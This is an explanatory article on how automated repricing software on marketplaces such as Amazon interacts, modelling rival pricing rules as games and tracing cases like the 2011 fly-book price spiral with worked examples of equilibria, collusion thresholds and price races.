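# Predicting how pricing algorithms interact, and why they go wrong

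## What pricing software does and why its results depend on other sellers

Algorithmic pricing means letting software set prices. Hotels and airlines have done this for decades. In online retail, the usual tool is a repricer, a program that changes a seller's prices automatically, typically in response to other sellers' prices. A shop with thousands of products cannot track every competitor by hand, but a repricer can do it for a monthly fee. Many competitors use repricers too, so one program's price change can trigger another's, and no seller can work out its profit from its own settings alone. Game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, can be used to study these interactions.

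Repricers are easy to get. In *Pricing algorithms out of the box*, Calzolari and Hanspach (2024) counted 185 of them from 130 firms. About half of the vendors publish no fees. Among those that do, the median first-month cost for a small shop with ten products is 197 euros for vendors that list fees in euros and 75 dollars for those that list them in dollars. Amazon offers its own repricer for free.

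### How a repricer works on Amazon

When several sellers offer the same product on Amazon, an undisclosed algorithm picks one offer as the default and places it next to the purchase button. Sellers call this spot the Buy Box, and Amazon now also calls it the Featured Offer. *An Empirical Analysis of Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon Marketplace* (Chen, Mislove and Wilson) cites an estimate that 82% of Amazon's sales went through the Buy Box.

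Chen and colleagues followed 1,000 best-selling products for six weeks in 2015 and trained a classifier to predict, from seven features of each seller, which one would win the Buy Box. Two measures of the gap between a seller's price and the lowest price carried 69% of the weight. Most of the rest went to customer feedback and whether the seller was Amazon itself. Predicting that the cheapest seller would win was right only 50 to 60% of the time, so a low price helps a great deal but doesn't guarantee the Buy Box. According to Musolff's *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars and Tacit Collusion*, a 1% price cut by a rival would reduce the demand a seller receives through the Buy Box by more than half.

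A repricer can react only to the information it receives. Amazon's *Notification Type Values*, a page for software developers, describes the main message. Amazon sends it when any of the top 20 offers for a product changes, when the price at outside retailers changes, or when the Buy Box gets a new winner or price. Amazon ranks these offers by price plus shipping, minus its loyalty points. It also supplies a target price that sellers can use to improve their chances of winning the Buy Box. A repricer therefore gets good information about rivals' prices, but usually none about the costs, limits and instructions behind them.

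The program computes a new price from these inputs and sends it back. The vendors in Calzolari and Hanspach's sample typically claim a delay of a few minutes at most, even for hundreds or thousands of products. Sellers can slow the exchange with a setting, described in Amazon's *Price Adjustment Automation Workflows Guide*, that bundles messages over five or ten minutes. Even at that pace, two repricers can respond to each other's price changes dozens of times a day with no person watching.

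What the program does with a message depends on the seller's settings. Amazon's tool can compare a price with the Buy Box offer, the lowest price on Amazon or the lowest price elsewhere, and Amazon's *Automate pricing* also lists rules that react to the seller's sales volume. The seller also sets a minimum price, which protects the margin, and a maximum price. The maximum is useful because pricing programs can push prices up as well as down. Chen and colleagues recall a case in which two programs pushed a used textbook to some $23 million. According to Amazon's *What is Automate Pricing?*, if a seller leaves the maximum blank, the tool keeps the price from rising significantly above recent prices.

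Amazon can also make an offer ineligible for the Buy Box because of its price alone, whatever competitors do, and Amazon's *Product Pricing API and Notifications FAQ* describes a separate warning for this. Any account of how sellers' programs will interact should therefore include the platform's rules.

### How common repricers are

Estimates of how common pricing software is vary widely, partly because they count different things. Chen and colleagues had no direct evidence of who used software, so they searched for sellers who changed their prices at least 20 times and closely tracked a target, such as the lowest competing price. They found 543 such sellers across the 1,641 best-selling products they followed in 2014 and 2015. These were 38% of the sellers who changed prices that often and only 2.4% of all sellers in the data, but they offered 513 of the products, nearly a third.

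Later figures are higher. *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2017 European Commission report in which a majority of online firms tracked competitors' prices and two-thirds of those firms used pricing software. According to research that Calzolari and Hanspach cite, algorithms may set the prices of over half the sellers on Bol.com, the biggest Dutch and Belgian marketplace. But Nova, which sells analytics to Amazon sellers, reports that 60% of them used no repricing tool in 2026, up from 33% in 2021. Nova's figure deserves little weight, because it comes from a vendor and the survey behind it is hard to trace, and it would still leave 40% of sellers using a repricer.

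Repricing software also affects sellers that don't use it. An event study in *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion* found that firms cut their prices by 16.93% after they started using a repricer, and that market prices fell by 9.67%. Some vendors have since added rules that regularly raise the price again in the hope that competitors will follow, though the resulting price cycles are still fairly rare.

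### Fixed rules, learning algorithms and language models

The simplest repricers, and by most accounts the most common, apply a pricing rule, which is a fixed instruction that turns observed prices into the seller's next price. Calzolari and Hanspach give an example from a tool called Prisync, in which the seller's price stays 5 euros above the cheapest competitor's as long as it covers cost plus 5 euros. Such rules can use a lot of data and contain many conditions, but they don't change once the seller saves them, so the same inputs always produce the same price.

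A learning algorithm adjusts its prices based on the profits from earlier ones. After charging 80 for a day, it has profit data for 80 but not for 70 or 90. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2025) describes the resulting trade-off between exploiting the best price found so far and exploring others that may earn more but may also lose money. As the algorithm gathers more data, its response to the same rival price can change.

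Language-model agents are the newest kind of pricing software. A large language model is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that produces text in reply to written instructions. Given a description of the market and a goal, it can advise a seller, write a pricing rule or choose each price itself. Hillenbrand and colleagues document a commercial software assistant that advises sellers, and in their own simulations they had language models fill in the same rule-building form that human participants used. It is unclear how widely sellers use language models for pricing. Several vendors offer fully autonomous "AI" repricing, but the code is proprietary, so outsiders cannot tell whether it uses a language model. Donovan reports in *How Marketplace Sellers Are Using AI* that most sellers still describe AI as something that writes bullet points for product listings, while some with nine-figure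 sales are building their own tools.

Advertising is a poor guide to which kind of software a seller has bought. Of the 185 products in Calzolari and Hanspach's sample, 55% were advertised as using AI and 27% as self-learning, but the researchers could not verify either claim. Drawing on a 2023 study, Hillenbrand and colleagues judge that rule-based tools are far more common in online commerce than complex AI.

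### Two sellers and two prices

In game theory, a game consists of players, the strategies each player can choose, and a payoff for each player under every combination of strategies. In a pricing game, the players are sellers and the payoffs are profits. If the sellers set their prices only once, a strategy is just a price.

Suppose two sellers offer similar products. Each seller's unit sales equal 90 minus its own price plus half its rival's price, costs are zero, and each can charge either 60 or 90. If both charge 60, each sells 90 − 60 + 30 = 60 units and earns 60 × 60 = 3,600. If both charge 90, each sells 45 units but earns 4,050. If one charges 60 and the other 90, the cheaper seller sells 75 units and earns 4,500, while the more expensive one sells 30 and earns 2,700. In the table, seller A's profit comes first in each cell.

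| | B charges 60 | B charges 90 |
|---|---|---|
| A charges 60 | 3,600 / 3,600 | 4,500 / 2,700 |
| A charges 90 | 2,700 / 4,500 | 4,050 / 4,050 |

A best response is the choice that earns a seller the most, given what the others do. If B charges 60, A earns 3,600 by charging 60 and 2,700 by charging 90. If B charges 90, A earns 4,500 by charging 60 and 4,050 by charging 90. Charging 60 is therefore A's best response to either price, and the same holds for B.

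A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which each is a best response to the others, so that no seller gains by changing its own choice alone. Here the only one is 60 and 60. Both sellers would prefer 90 and 90, which would bring each of them 450 more, but from there each could gain another 450 by dropping to 60 while the other stayed put. Game theorists call this structure a prisoner's dilemma. It holds no mistake or malfunction: two sellers who both calculate correctly end up with the smaller profit. (Buyers, of course, are better off.)

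The competitive price in this market is 60, which would be the equilibrium even if the sellers could choose any price, provided they set prices once, at the same time and independently. The joint-profit price, which a monopolist owning both sellers would set, is 90.

Undercutting shifts fewer sales in this example than in Amazon's Buy Box. When both sellers charge 60, a seller that cuts its price by 1% takes 0.5% of the other's sales, whereas Musolff reports a loss of more than half in the Buy Box. Sellers on Amazon therefore have a much stronger incentive to undercut, and they lose much more when they are undercut.

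Sellers also meet more than once. In a repeated game, players face the same situation repeatedly, and a strategy is a plan for responding to what has happened so far, which is close to what a repricer contains. Suppose both sellers charge 90, and A drops to 60 and gains 450 in that round. If B then drops to 60 and stays there, A earns 3,600 instead of 4,050 in every later round, a loss of 450 each time. By the second of these rounds, A is worse off than if it had stayed at 90. A seller that expects this reaction and cares enough about later profits will stay at 90 without any agreement with its rival. Seller Snap, one of the vendors that Hillenbrand and colleagues quote, uses this reasoning to promote a "cooperative" strategy to Amazon sellers.

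### What it means to predict the outcome

Predicting the exact path of prices in such a market requires knowing the sellers' rules, their starting prices and the order in which they move. Suppose each seller's rule is to copy the rival's last price, and that A starts at 90 and B at 60. If both update at the same moment, they swap prices every round forever, and each earns 3,600 on average. If they take turns and A moves first, A comes down to 60 and both stay there. If B moves first, B goes up to 90 and both stay at 90, earning 4,050. A seller rarely has all the information needed to make such a forecast about a competitor.

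Often an observer knows only what the sellers want. The prediction is then a Nash equilibrium, in which no well-informed seller would gain by changing strategy alone. It doesn't explain how sellers reach that point, and it is only as accurate as the payoffs assumed for them. Calzolari and Hanspach note that vendors also market repricers for maximising revenue or meeting inventory targets, and a seller who needs to empty a warehouse isn't trying to maximise the profits in the table.

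A market may also have so many equilibria that its price is hard to predict. According to the folk theorem, which Bichler and colleagues summarise, sufficiently patient players in a repeated game can sustain a wide range of payoffs in equilibrium. The problem remains when sellers commit to a rule in advance. In the experiment by Hillenbrand and colleagues, each participant submitted a complete pricing rule before 50 rounds of play and could not revise it during them, so choosing a rule was a game played once. The form allowed 67,068 distinct rules but only nine prices, from 2 to 10, and each price could persist in some equilibrium. Knowing that both sellers want profit and reason well therefore does little to narrow down the price in such a market.

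A realistic forecast for programs that learn is a range of outcomes, because where they end up can depend on which prices they happened to try early on. Researchers therefore run the same simulation many times and report the range. Schildknecht (2026), in *Tacit Algorithmic Collusion*, repeated a well-known simulation of learning sellers and found profit gains of 70 to 90%, on a scale where 0 is competitive profits and 100% is a monopolist's profits. In the two-seller example, that would correspond to a profit of between 3,915 and 4,005 for each seller, although the same programs might not do as well under different demand. Other simulations have produced no such gains, and Bichler and colleagues write that no comprehensive theory yet explains when learning programs settle at an equilibrium, cycle or behave chaotically.

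Which sort of forecast is possible depends on how the software is used as well as what kind it is. If a seller trains a learning algorithm and then switches the learning off, the result may be an ordinary rule whose prices anyone with a copy can trace step by step. The same is true of a pricing rule that a language model writes once and that then runs unchanged. A language model that chooses every price afresh is harder to predict, because the same instructions can produce different answers each time.

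## Writing a market of automated sellers down as a game

An analyst can model a market with repricers as a game by specifying, in order, the players, the prices they can charge, demand, costs, the information each program receives, who moves when, and what each owner wants. An analyst who skips a step will usually still get a prediction, but it will describe a different market.

### What to write down

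Each seller has an owner, who wants something from the sales, and a program, which follows instructions to set the price. Often a vendor wrote the program and chose its default settings, and a platform hosts the sale, each with its own interests. Hillenbrand and colleagues point out that a platform that takes a commission on sales gains from higher prices, and that a vendor may steer clients away from price wars because profitable clients keep paying their subscriptions. If a platform took a tenth of revenue in the running example, it would collect 720 per round with both sellers at 60 and 810 with both at 90. An analyst who lists only the two sellers will treat the default settings as neutral, and may not notice that both sellers got them from the same vendor.

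The analyst next lists the prices each seller can charge, including any minimum and maximum set in the repricer. In the experiment by Hillenbrand and colleagues, costs were zero but the lowest possible price was 2, so the competitive price was 2 because nobody could undercut it. An analyst who overlooked the minimum would have predicted a price close to zero.

Demand gives each seller's sales at every combination of prices, and a seller's profit is those sales times the difference between its price and its unit cost. Equilibrium prices depend heavily on the form of demand, as Bichler and colleagues describe. If every buyer goes to the cheapest seller and all sellers have the same costs, the equilibrium price equals cost. If one seller has lower costs, it typically charges the other's cost or slightly less. If the products differ enough that some buyers stay with the more expensive seller,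 as in the running example, equilibrium prices are above cost but below the monopoly price.

The next item is what information each program receives. If B's program doesn't receive A's price, A can cut its price without risking a response from B. The order of moves can also change the outcome. The two copying programs described earlier settled at 60 if A moved first and at 90 if B did. When sellers take turns, as in the experiment, each price stays in force while the rival responds to it, so no period can be analysed separately from the one before.

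The last item is what each owner wants, which may differ from the goal in the software. What an owner loses from such a difference is easier to see once we know what happens when both programs pursue profit.

### Where 60 and 90 come from

If the rival charges r, a seller that charges p earns p × (90 − p + r/2). This profit is zero when p is 0, because the seller gives the product away, and when p is 90 + r/2, because nobody buys. Profit is a parabola in p, so it peaks halfway between these two prices. The seller's best response is therefore to charge 45 + r/4, or 67.5 if the rival charges 90.

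In a Nash equilibrium, each seller's price is a best response to the other's. The sellers are identical, so both charge the same price p, and solving p = 45 + p/4 gives p = 60.

A monopolist that owned both sellers would set the same price p for each. Each would sell 90 − p/2 units and earn p × (90 − p/2), which is zero at prices of 0 and 180 and highest at 90. The monopolist charges more than the competing sellers because a price cut on one product takes sales from its other product, a loss that a competing seller ignores.

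An analyst who leaves out a cost or a price limit can predict the wrong prices. If A pays 15 for each unit, its best response rises by half that cost, to 52.5 + r/4, and the equilibrium prices become 68 for A and 62 for B. An analyst who assumed zero costs would expect both sellers to charge 60, and might mistake ordinary competition for collusion. If A has no costs but its repricer has a maximum price of 50, A charges 50 and B's best response is 57.5.

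### When the program has the wrong goal

Calzolari and Hanspach describe a tool from the vendor BQool that offers strategies ranging from maximum turnover to maximum profit per unit. Neither goal is the same as maximising total profit. In the running example, every price cut adds sales, so a program that maximises units sold sets the seller's minimum price whatever the rival does. Suppose A's minimum is 20 and B's program maximises profit. B then charges 50, and A sells 95 units and earns 1,900, compared with 60 units and 3,600 in the competitive equilibrium. A program that maximises profit per unit sets the maximum price, even if hardly anyone buys.

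Buy Box share has the same problem as units sold. A seller can raise its share by cutting its price, so a program could hit its target every day while its owner loses money.

A milder version of this error is harder to notice. Suppose A's program values each sale at 30 more than the price, perhaps because the owner wants a better sales rank. Its best response falls to 30 + r/4, and the equilibrium prices become 44 for A and 56 for B. A's sales rise from 60 to 74 units, which looks like success, but its profit falls by almost a tenth, to 3,256. Nothing is wrong with B's program, but its profit also falls, to 3,136.

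Owners can also deliberately give their managers a goal other than profit. Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, studied two firms whose owners choose how to pay their managers. The managers then compete, each knowing the other's pay scheme and maximising a weighted combination of profit and sales revenue. When the firms compete by choosing quantities, owners reward sales, because a manager who produces more leads the rival to produce less. When they compete on price with differentiated products, owners discourage sales, because a manager who charges more leads the rival to charge more too.

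With zero costs, revenue and profit are the same, so the running example needs a different instruction to show this effect. Suppose A's owner tells the program to treat each unit as if it cost 7.5. The equilibrium prices become 64 for A and 61 for B. A's profit rises slightly, from 3,600 to 3,616, and B's rises more, to 3,721. A gains only because B raises its price in response. If B stayed at 60, A would earn 3,586. An unusual goal can therefore be a mistake or a clever strategy, depending on how the rival reacts, and an analyst has to know both programs' goals to tell which.

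### From thousands of prices to one choice of rules

An owner who saves a pricing rule and leaves it alone makes only one decision, even if the two repricers then make thousands of price changes in a month. Given demand and costs, the two rules, the starting prices and the order of moves determine every later price and profit. The game can therefore be written as a single choice of rule by each owner, which keeps it manageable. The payoffs for each pair of rules are the profits the two sellers earn over the period.

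Hillenbrand and colleagues analysed their 50-period market this way. They merged rules that always behaved alike, which left the 67,068 distinct rules mentioned earlier. They then calculated expected profits for all of the roughly 4.5 billion pairings and searched for pairs in which each rule was a best response to the other.

Suppose both sellers in the running example set their prices at the same time each day for 50 days, and each owner chooses one of three rules: always charge 60, always charge 90, or match. The matching rule starts at 90 and then copies the rival's price from the day before. The table shows the average daily profits for each pair of rules, with A's first.

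| | B always charges 60 | B always charges 90 | B matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| A always charges 60 | 3,600 / 3,600 | 4,500 / 2,700 | 3,618 / 3,582 |
| A always charges 90 | 2,700 / 4,500 | 4,050 / 4,050 | 4,050 / 4,050 |
| A matches | 3,582 / 3,618 | 4,050 / 4,050 | 4,050 / 4,050 |

For instance, if A always charges 60 and B matches, A earns 4,500 on the first day and 3,600 on each of the other 49, an average of 3,618 a day.

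The game has two equilibria, one in which both owners choose 60 and one in which both choose to match. Two matching rules produce the same prices as two rules fixed at 90, but only the matching pair is an equilibrium. A rival can gain by undercutting a rule fixed at 90, and a matching rule removes most of that gain.

The result also depends on which rules are available. Suppose owners could choose a rule that matches for 49 days and charges 60 on the last. It would earn 4,059 against a matching rule, so two matching rules would no longer be an equilibrium. If both owners adopted the new rule, each could gain by cutting its price on day 49 instead, and the same reasoning would apply to each earlier day, back to the first. This undercutting can't start in the table, because none of the three rules counts days. Hillenbrand and colleagues likewise limited participants to rules that treat every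 period after the first in the same way.

Even an owner who never reaches an equilibrium may want to know how good a rule is against a particular rival. The score of a rule, which Hillenbrand and colleagues call its optimality, is:

score = the rule's profit against the rival ÷ the highest profit any available rule could earn against that rival

A rule's score depends on its rival, and a score of 1 means that the rule is a best response to that rival. Always charging 60 scores 3,618 ÷ 4,050, or 0.89, against a rival that matches. Matching scores 1 against another matching rule, more than 0.99 against a rival that always charges 60, and 0.90 against a rival that always charges 90, which it fails to exploit.

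The product of the two sellers' scores measures how close the pair is to equilibrium, and a product of 1 means the pair is an equilibrium. A high score doesn't guarantee a high profit. Two sellers fixed at 60 both score 1 and earn 3,600 each, but two matching sellers also score 1 and earn 4,050 each. The score also depends on which rules are available. If the owners could choose any fixed price, the best profit against a rival fixed at 90 would rise from 4,500 to 4,556, and the score of matching would fall from 0.90 to 0.89. The ratio makes sense only if the best available profit is above zero.

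### Does game theory fit software?

The argument for analysing repricers this way has four premises:

1. Owners prefer some results to others, and usually prefer more profit to less.
2. Each owner's profit depends on the rivals' rules as well as its own.
3. Rules stay in force long enough for each pair to have a stable average profit.
4. Owners replace a rule when they find that another would earn noticeably more.

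If all four premises hold, pairs of rules tend to disappear when either seller could do much better by switching to another rule, so the pairs that last are close to a Nash equilibrium. The premise that owners replace poor rules is the easiest to doubt. Without it, an analyst can still fill in the payoff table and calculate scores, but has less reason to expect an equilibrium.

The payoff table applies even to software that doesn't reason. A fixed rule, for example, earns the same profit as a person who charges the same prices after careful thought. The equilibrium depends on how the owner chooses the rule.

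*The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) uses a weaker standard than full rationality for programs that learn. A program's regret is how much more profit per round it would have made by always charging the single price that was best in hindsight. A program is no-regret if its regret shrinks towards zero over many rounds, whatever its rivals do. Some very simple programs achieve this by choosing prices at random, giving more weight to those that would have earned more so far. They don't need to model their rivals' reasoning, but their behaviour is compatible with more outcomes than Nash equilibrium allows.

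Hartline also gives a reason to be cautious about Nash equilibrium. Under standard assumptions in computer science, no algorithm can find an equilibrium of every two-player game in a reasonable time, and people can't be expected to do better. This isn't a problem for a table with nine cells, but it could be for a market with many sellers and complicated rules.

Another objection is that many owners probably set up a repricer and forget about it. This supports the premise that rules stay in force but undermines the premise that owners replace poor ones. In such cases, we can take the neglected rule as given and calculate the attentive owner's best response. If B's owner leaves the price fixed at 90, A does best by charging 67.5, which earns A 4,556 and B 3,038. This is a sensible prediction for as long as B's owner isn't paying attention, though it isn't an equilibrium, because B could earn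 more by changing its price.

The most serious objection is that owners don't know their rivals' rules. Fershtman and Judd assume that managers know each other's incentives, and argue that repeated play would presumably reveal them. But prices reveal only the parts of a rule that have been used. If both sellers have charged 90 from the start, A can't tell whether B would stay at 90 or match a cut.

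A can still use the payoff table by assigning probabilities to B's possible rules. Compared with always charging 90, always charging 60 over the 50 days would gain A 450 a day if B's price were fixed at 90 and lose it 432 a day if B matched. If these are A's only two options, A should stay at 90 if it thinks the chance that B matches is above about 51%. A could also test B's rule by charging 60 for one day and then returning to 90. If B matches, the test costs A 900 over two days. Equilibrium is less certain when owners don't know each other's rules, because an owner who never runs the test may keep a poor rule indefinitely.

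### The folk theorem and its price

The 50-day example had a fixed end. Now suppose that the sellers expect to compete indefinitely and can choose any price. Each plans to charge 90 as long as both have always done so, and otherwise to charge 60 forever. The threat to charge 60 is credible because 60 is each seller's best response when the other charges 60.

The plan holds only if the sellers care enough about later profits. Let d be the value today of one unit of profit in the next period, which is below 1 because money is worth less later and the market may not last. A seller that breaks the plan does best by charging 67.5, which earns 4,556 instead of 4,050, a gain of about 506. It then loses 450 in every later period, as in the earlier example, and those losses together are worth 450 × d/(1 − d) today. They outweigh the gain if d is at least about 0.53. A period is the time a rival takes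 to react, so for sellers with fast repricers d is close to 1 and the condition is easy to meet.

The trouble is that the same threat can hold any common price p above 60, not just 90, if d is at least 9(p − 60)/(p + 420). That minimum is 0.18 for a price of 70, 0.36 for 80 and 0.69 for 100. If d is 0.9, the sellers can keep up any common price from 60 to about 113, including prices so high that both would earn more at 90.

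Under the folk theorem mentioned earlier, patient players can sustain any achievable combination of payoffs that gives each player more than the lowest payoff the others can force on it. In the running example, the worst B can do to A is charge 0, and A's best response is then to charge 45 and earn 2,025. Any common price that earns each seller more than 2,025 can therefore be sustained in equilibrium, which means any price from about 27 to 153. Sustaining a price below 60 takes a harsher threat than a return to 60, but such threats exist.

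This range makes the theorem a poor forecasting tool. It allows a market price of 75 or 105, so observing either price does little to test the theory. The theorem is more useful for checking an explanation. Anyone who claims that a threat keeps the price at 90 should be able to say what the threat is, whether the rival's program can carry it out, and how much later profits matter. To predict a particular price, an analyst needs more facts, such as the starting prices and vendors' default rules. The plan described here is also fragile, because a single clearance sale or misread price would make both sellers charge 60 permanently.

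### Programs that read each other's code

High prices can also hold when sellers set prices only once, if their programs can read each other's code. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, studied games in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's program as a text file. In the running example, each seller could submit a program that charges 90 if the other program is identical to it and 60 otherwise. If both do, each charges 90 and earns 4,050. A seller that submits anything else faces a rival charging 60 and can earn at most 3,600, so neither gains by switching.

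Tennenholtz calls such a pair a program equilibrium, and proved that these equilibria can again support any achievable payoffs that give each player at least what the others could hold it down to. In a repeated market, a matching rule reacts to a price cut only after the rival has profited from it, whereas a program that reads code reacts to the rival's instructions before either seller has charged anything.

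Ordinary repricers can't do this, because they receive rivals' offers but not their code. Two sellers who use the same default setting aren't in a program equilibrium either, since neither program checks the other's code. A vendor that serves both sellers could in principle add such a check, because it has both sets of instructions.

Even when programs can read each other's code, the equilibria they reach by comparing files are "very brittle", as Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer put it in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*. An extra space in one file would make two otherwise identical programs fail the comparison and charge 60. They also study programs that run each other and respond to what the other does, so that two programs that behave alike get the same treatment. Two such programs could go on simulating each other forever, so each has a small chance at every step of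 acting without running the other. Cooper and colleagues note that simple programs of this kind can't support every outcome in Tennenholtz's theorem, even with only two players.

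## Tracing two fixed rules against each other

An analyst who has both sellers' instructions can work out every later price in advance, which their repricers can't do. The analyst doesn't have to assume anything about what the owners want or how well they reason, because a saved rule runs the same way whether or not it makes money. Using a spreadsheet, the analyst applies the rule of the seller that moves first to the other seller's current price, rounds to the nearest cent, and enforces any minimum or maximum. The analyst then does the same for the other seller, and repeats both steps.

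### *The Making of a Fly*

In April 2011, a researcher in a Berkeley biology laboratory went to Amazon to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print 1992 book on developmental biology. The head of the laboratory, Eisen (2011), reported in his blog post *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies* that there were 15 used copies from $35.54 and two new ones, the cheaper at $1,730,045.91. Nanopolitan's *Internet Meme of the Day* (2011) lists the other new copy at $2,198,177.95. Both sellers of the new copies looked legitimate, as profnath had over 8,000 ratings in the past year and bordeebook had over 125,000.

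The next day both copies cost nearly $2.8 million. Eisen kept reloading the page until he worked out the pattern. Once a day, profnath set its price to 0.9983 times bordeebook's. Some hours later, bordeebook set its price to 1.270589 times profnath's new one. Multiplying the two numbers gives 1.2684, so each round raised both prices by almost 27%.

The table starts from bordeebook's price on the first day and compares the prices that the two rules imply with the ones on record.

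| Rounds | Bordeebook's price, calculated | Bordeebook's price, recorded |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (starting price) | $2,198,177.95 |
| 1 | $2,788,233 | nearly $2.8 million |
| 2 | $3,536,675 | $3,536,675.57 |
| 10 | $23,698,697 | $23,698,655.93 |

After ten rounds the calculation is off by about $41, which rounding the multipliers could explain. The timing also fits, since Eisen watched the page from April 8 to 18, according to CNN's *A Flash Crash On Amazon?* (2011).

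On April 19, profnath's price fell to $106.23, and bordeebook applied its usual markup and charged $134.97. Eisen concluded that somebody had finally noticed. If the spiral had started from about that level, it would have needed 41 daily rounds to reach the prices the researcher first saw. That would mean nobody at either firm looked at the listing for nearly six weeks.

The same two rules, at one round a day, would have taken bordeebook's copy back up to about $349 by April 23 and $562 by April 25. The price did rise again, but by different amounts. Anderson's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* puts it at $237.19 on April 23, and CNN found a new copy at $976.98 on April 25. The Register's *Amazon algorithms price bio book at over $23m* reported that profnath had dropped out by April 26. A calculated price path is valid only until an owner edits a rule or withdraws the product.

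### Two rules that could each make sense alone

Neither seller explained its rule or replied to CNN, so we can only guess at their motives. Eisen guessed that profnath had a copy in stock and wanted to be the cheapest by a tiny margin. Bordeebook's rule puzzled him more, because a seller that always charges more than its rival should rarely sell anything. His preferred explanation was that bordeebook didn't have the book. It would rely on its better ratings to attract a buyer, then buy profnath's copy and send it on, so it had to charge well above profnath's price.

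Fees make this guess more plausible. Suppose profnath's price stayed at $40. Bordeebook would charge $50.82 and pay Amazon a $7.62 commission and a $1.35 closing fee, at the rates that Chen and colleagues list for the mid-2010s. After buying the book for $40, it would keep $1.85, before any difference in shipping. A 27% markup is therefore close to the least that such a reseller could charge without losing money. Pricing above a competitor wasn't unusual. Chen and colleagues found a number of sellers that tracked Amazon's price from 15 to 30% above it, and in one of their examples Amazon stayed slightly above the lowest offer.

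Either rule is harmless against a rival whose price is fixed. If bordeebook had stayed at $40, profnath would have moved to $39.93 and stopped. An owner who tested either rule against the previous day's prices would have found nothing wrong with it. Prices spiraled because the two rules responded to each other, and neither owner could see the other's rule.

### A test for any two rules

Many pricing rules have the form "a multiple of the rival's price, plus or minus a fixed amount". Suppose seller A charges a times B's price plus s, and seller B charges b times A's price plus t. After B has responded to A, and A to B:

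A's new price = ab × A's old price + (s + at)

The resting price is the one that this formula leaves unchanged:

A's resting price = (s + at) ÷ (1 − ab)

B's is (t + bs) ÷ (1 − ab). Subtracting the resting price from both sides of the first formula shows that each round multiplies A's distance from its resting price by ab. The path therefore depends on the product of the two multipliers:

- If the product is below 1 in size, the distance shrinks every round and prices settle, whatever the starting prices.
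- If it is above 1 in size, the distance grows without limit unless a minimum or maximum price stops it.
- If it is exactly 1, each round adds the same amount, s + at, and prices drift steadily up or down, or stay put if that amount is zero.

("In size" means ignoring a minus sign. The product is negative if one seller raises its price when the other cuts, and prices then jump from one side of the resting price to the other.)

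The best responses in the running example have this form, because each seller charges 45 plus a quarter of the rival's price. The product of the two slopes is 1/16, and the resting price is 60. If B starts at 90, A charges 67.50, B then drops to about 61.88, and A drops to about 60.47. The two programs get close to the competitive price within a few moves without calculating an equilibrium, because their designers built the best response into their rules.

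Other rules settle at prices that don't depend on demand. Suppose A stays 5 above B, like the Prisync rule described earlier, and B stays 10% below A. The product is 0.9, and prices settle at 50 for A and 45 for B. With the demand of the running example, A earns 3,125 and B 3,150, both less than the 3,600 each would earn at the competitive price. If B undercuts by 5% instead, prices settle at 100 and 95, and profits rise to 3,750 and 4,275. This small change in B's rule doubles A's price because a product close to 1 makes the divisor in the formula very small.

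In the fly case both fixed amounts were zero, so the resting price was zero and any positive price moved away from it. Profnath set its price at 0.9983 times bordeebook's, so the product of the two multipliers would exceed 1 if bordeebook's markup was above 1 ÷ 0.9983 − 1, or about 0.17%. Bordeebook's markup was roughly 160 times that. A markup of 1% would also have started a spiral, but prices would have taken 84 rounds to double instead of about three. To stop the spiral without a price limit, profnath would have had to undercut bordeebook by more than 21%.

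When the rules also add or subtract fixed amounts, multipliers whose product is above 1 can send prices down as well as up, depending on the starting price. Suppose A charges 6 less than 1.2 times B's price, and B matches A. The resting price is 30, but prices climb if they start at 31 and fall if they start at 29.

### The same spiral with a cap, and a race to the floor

If both fly-book sellers have a maximum price of $100 and profnath starts at $40, bordeebook's first three markups go through as before. The fourth would raise its price to about $104, so it stops at $100. Profnath moves to $99.83, bordeebook's rule again gives a price above $100, and neither price changes after that. If only profnath had the cap, it would stop at $100 and bordeebook at $127.06, so one cap is enough to end the spiral. The chief executive of Feedvisor, a repricing vendor, told CNN that running without such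 limits was "a very basic mistake". A cap doesn't ensure a sensible price, though, because the book ends up at whatever maximum an owner typed in, even if no buyer would pay more than $50.

When two sellers undercut each other, prices fall instead. Suppose each sets its price one cent below the other's, with a minimum of $12. One starts at $20, and they take turns changing their prices, with one change every five minutes. Both multipliers are 1, so prices drift down by one cent per change. Getting from $20 to $12 takes 800 changes, or 4,000 minutes, which is just under three days. The other seller's rule then gives $11.99, which is below its minimum, so it also stops at $12.

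The size of each price cut greatly affects how quickly prices reach the floor. Sellers can also set rules such as always charging $1 less than rivals, an example from the *Financial Times* quoted in *Sellers on Amazon use automatic tools which pushed a book on flies* (Hern, 2012). Two such rules would reach the floor in eight steps, or 40 minutes, while cuts of 1% would take 51 steps, or a little over four hours.

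If the minimums differ, the higher one determines where the price cuts stop. With a minimum of $12 for A and $10 for B, A stops at $12 and B stops at $11.99, so B never reaches its own minimum. Both prices would then stay there even if demand doubled the next day, because neither rule raises a price unless the rival changes its price first.

Real prices also fall, though usually less regularly. Beattie's Book Blog's *penny booksellers* (2015) quotes a *New York Times Magazine* account of used books that fall from full price to a few dollars in months, and to a penny within a couple of years. This is much slower than the fall calculated for two repricers, and a growing supply of second-hand copies would lower prices even without software, so the account is weak evidence about pricing rules. A first-hand account on downes.ca shows the mechanism more directly. Its writer saw marketplace bots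 compete to lower the price of his book, *Lauren Ipsum*, after which Amazon's own price matching took 28% off. He had expected to lose income, but Amazon bore the whole discount.

Hillenbrand and colleagues warned participants in their experiment about such a race to the bottom. They suggested a rule that returns to the maximum price when it can't undercut any further, so that prices fall and reset in a repeating cycle.

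### More than two sellers

With three or more sellers, a price change can pass through several others before it returns to the seller that made it. Suppose A prices 2% below B, B prices 3% below C, and C prices 10% above A. No two of them track each other, so an analyst who checked only pairs of sellers would miss the loop. The three multipliers give 0.98 × 0.97 × 1.10, or about 1.046, so all three prices rise by about 4.6% each time a change travels around it.

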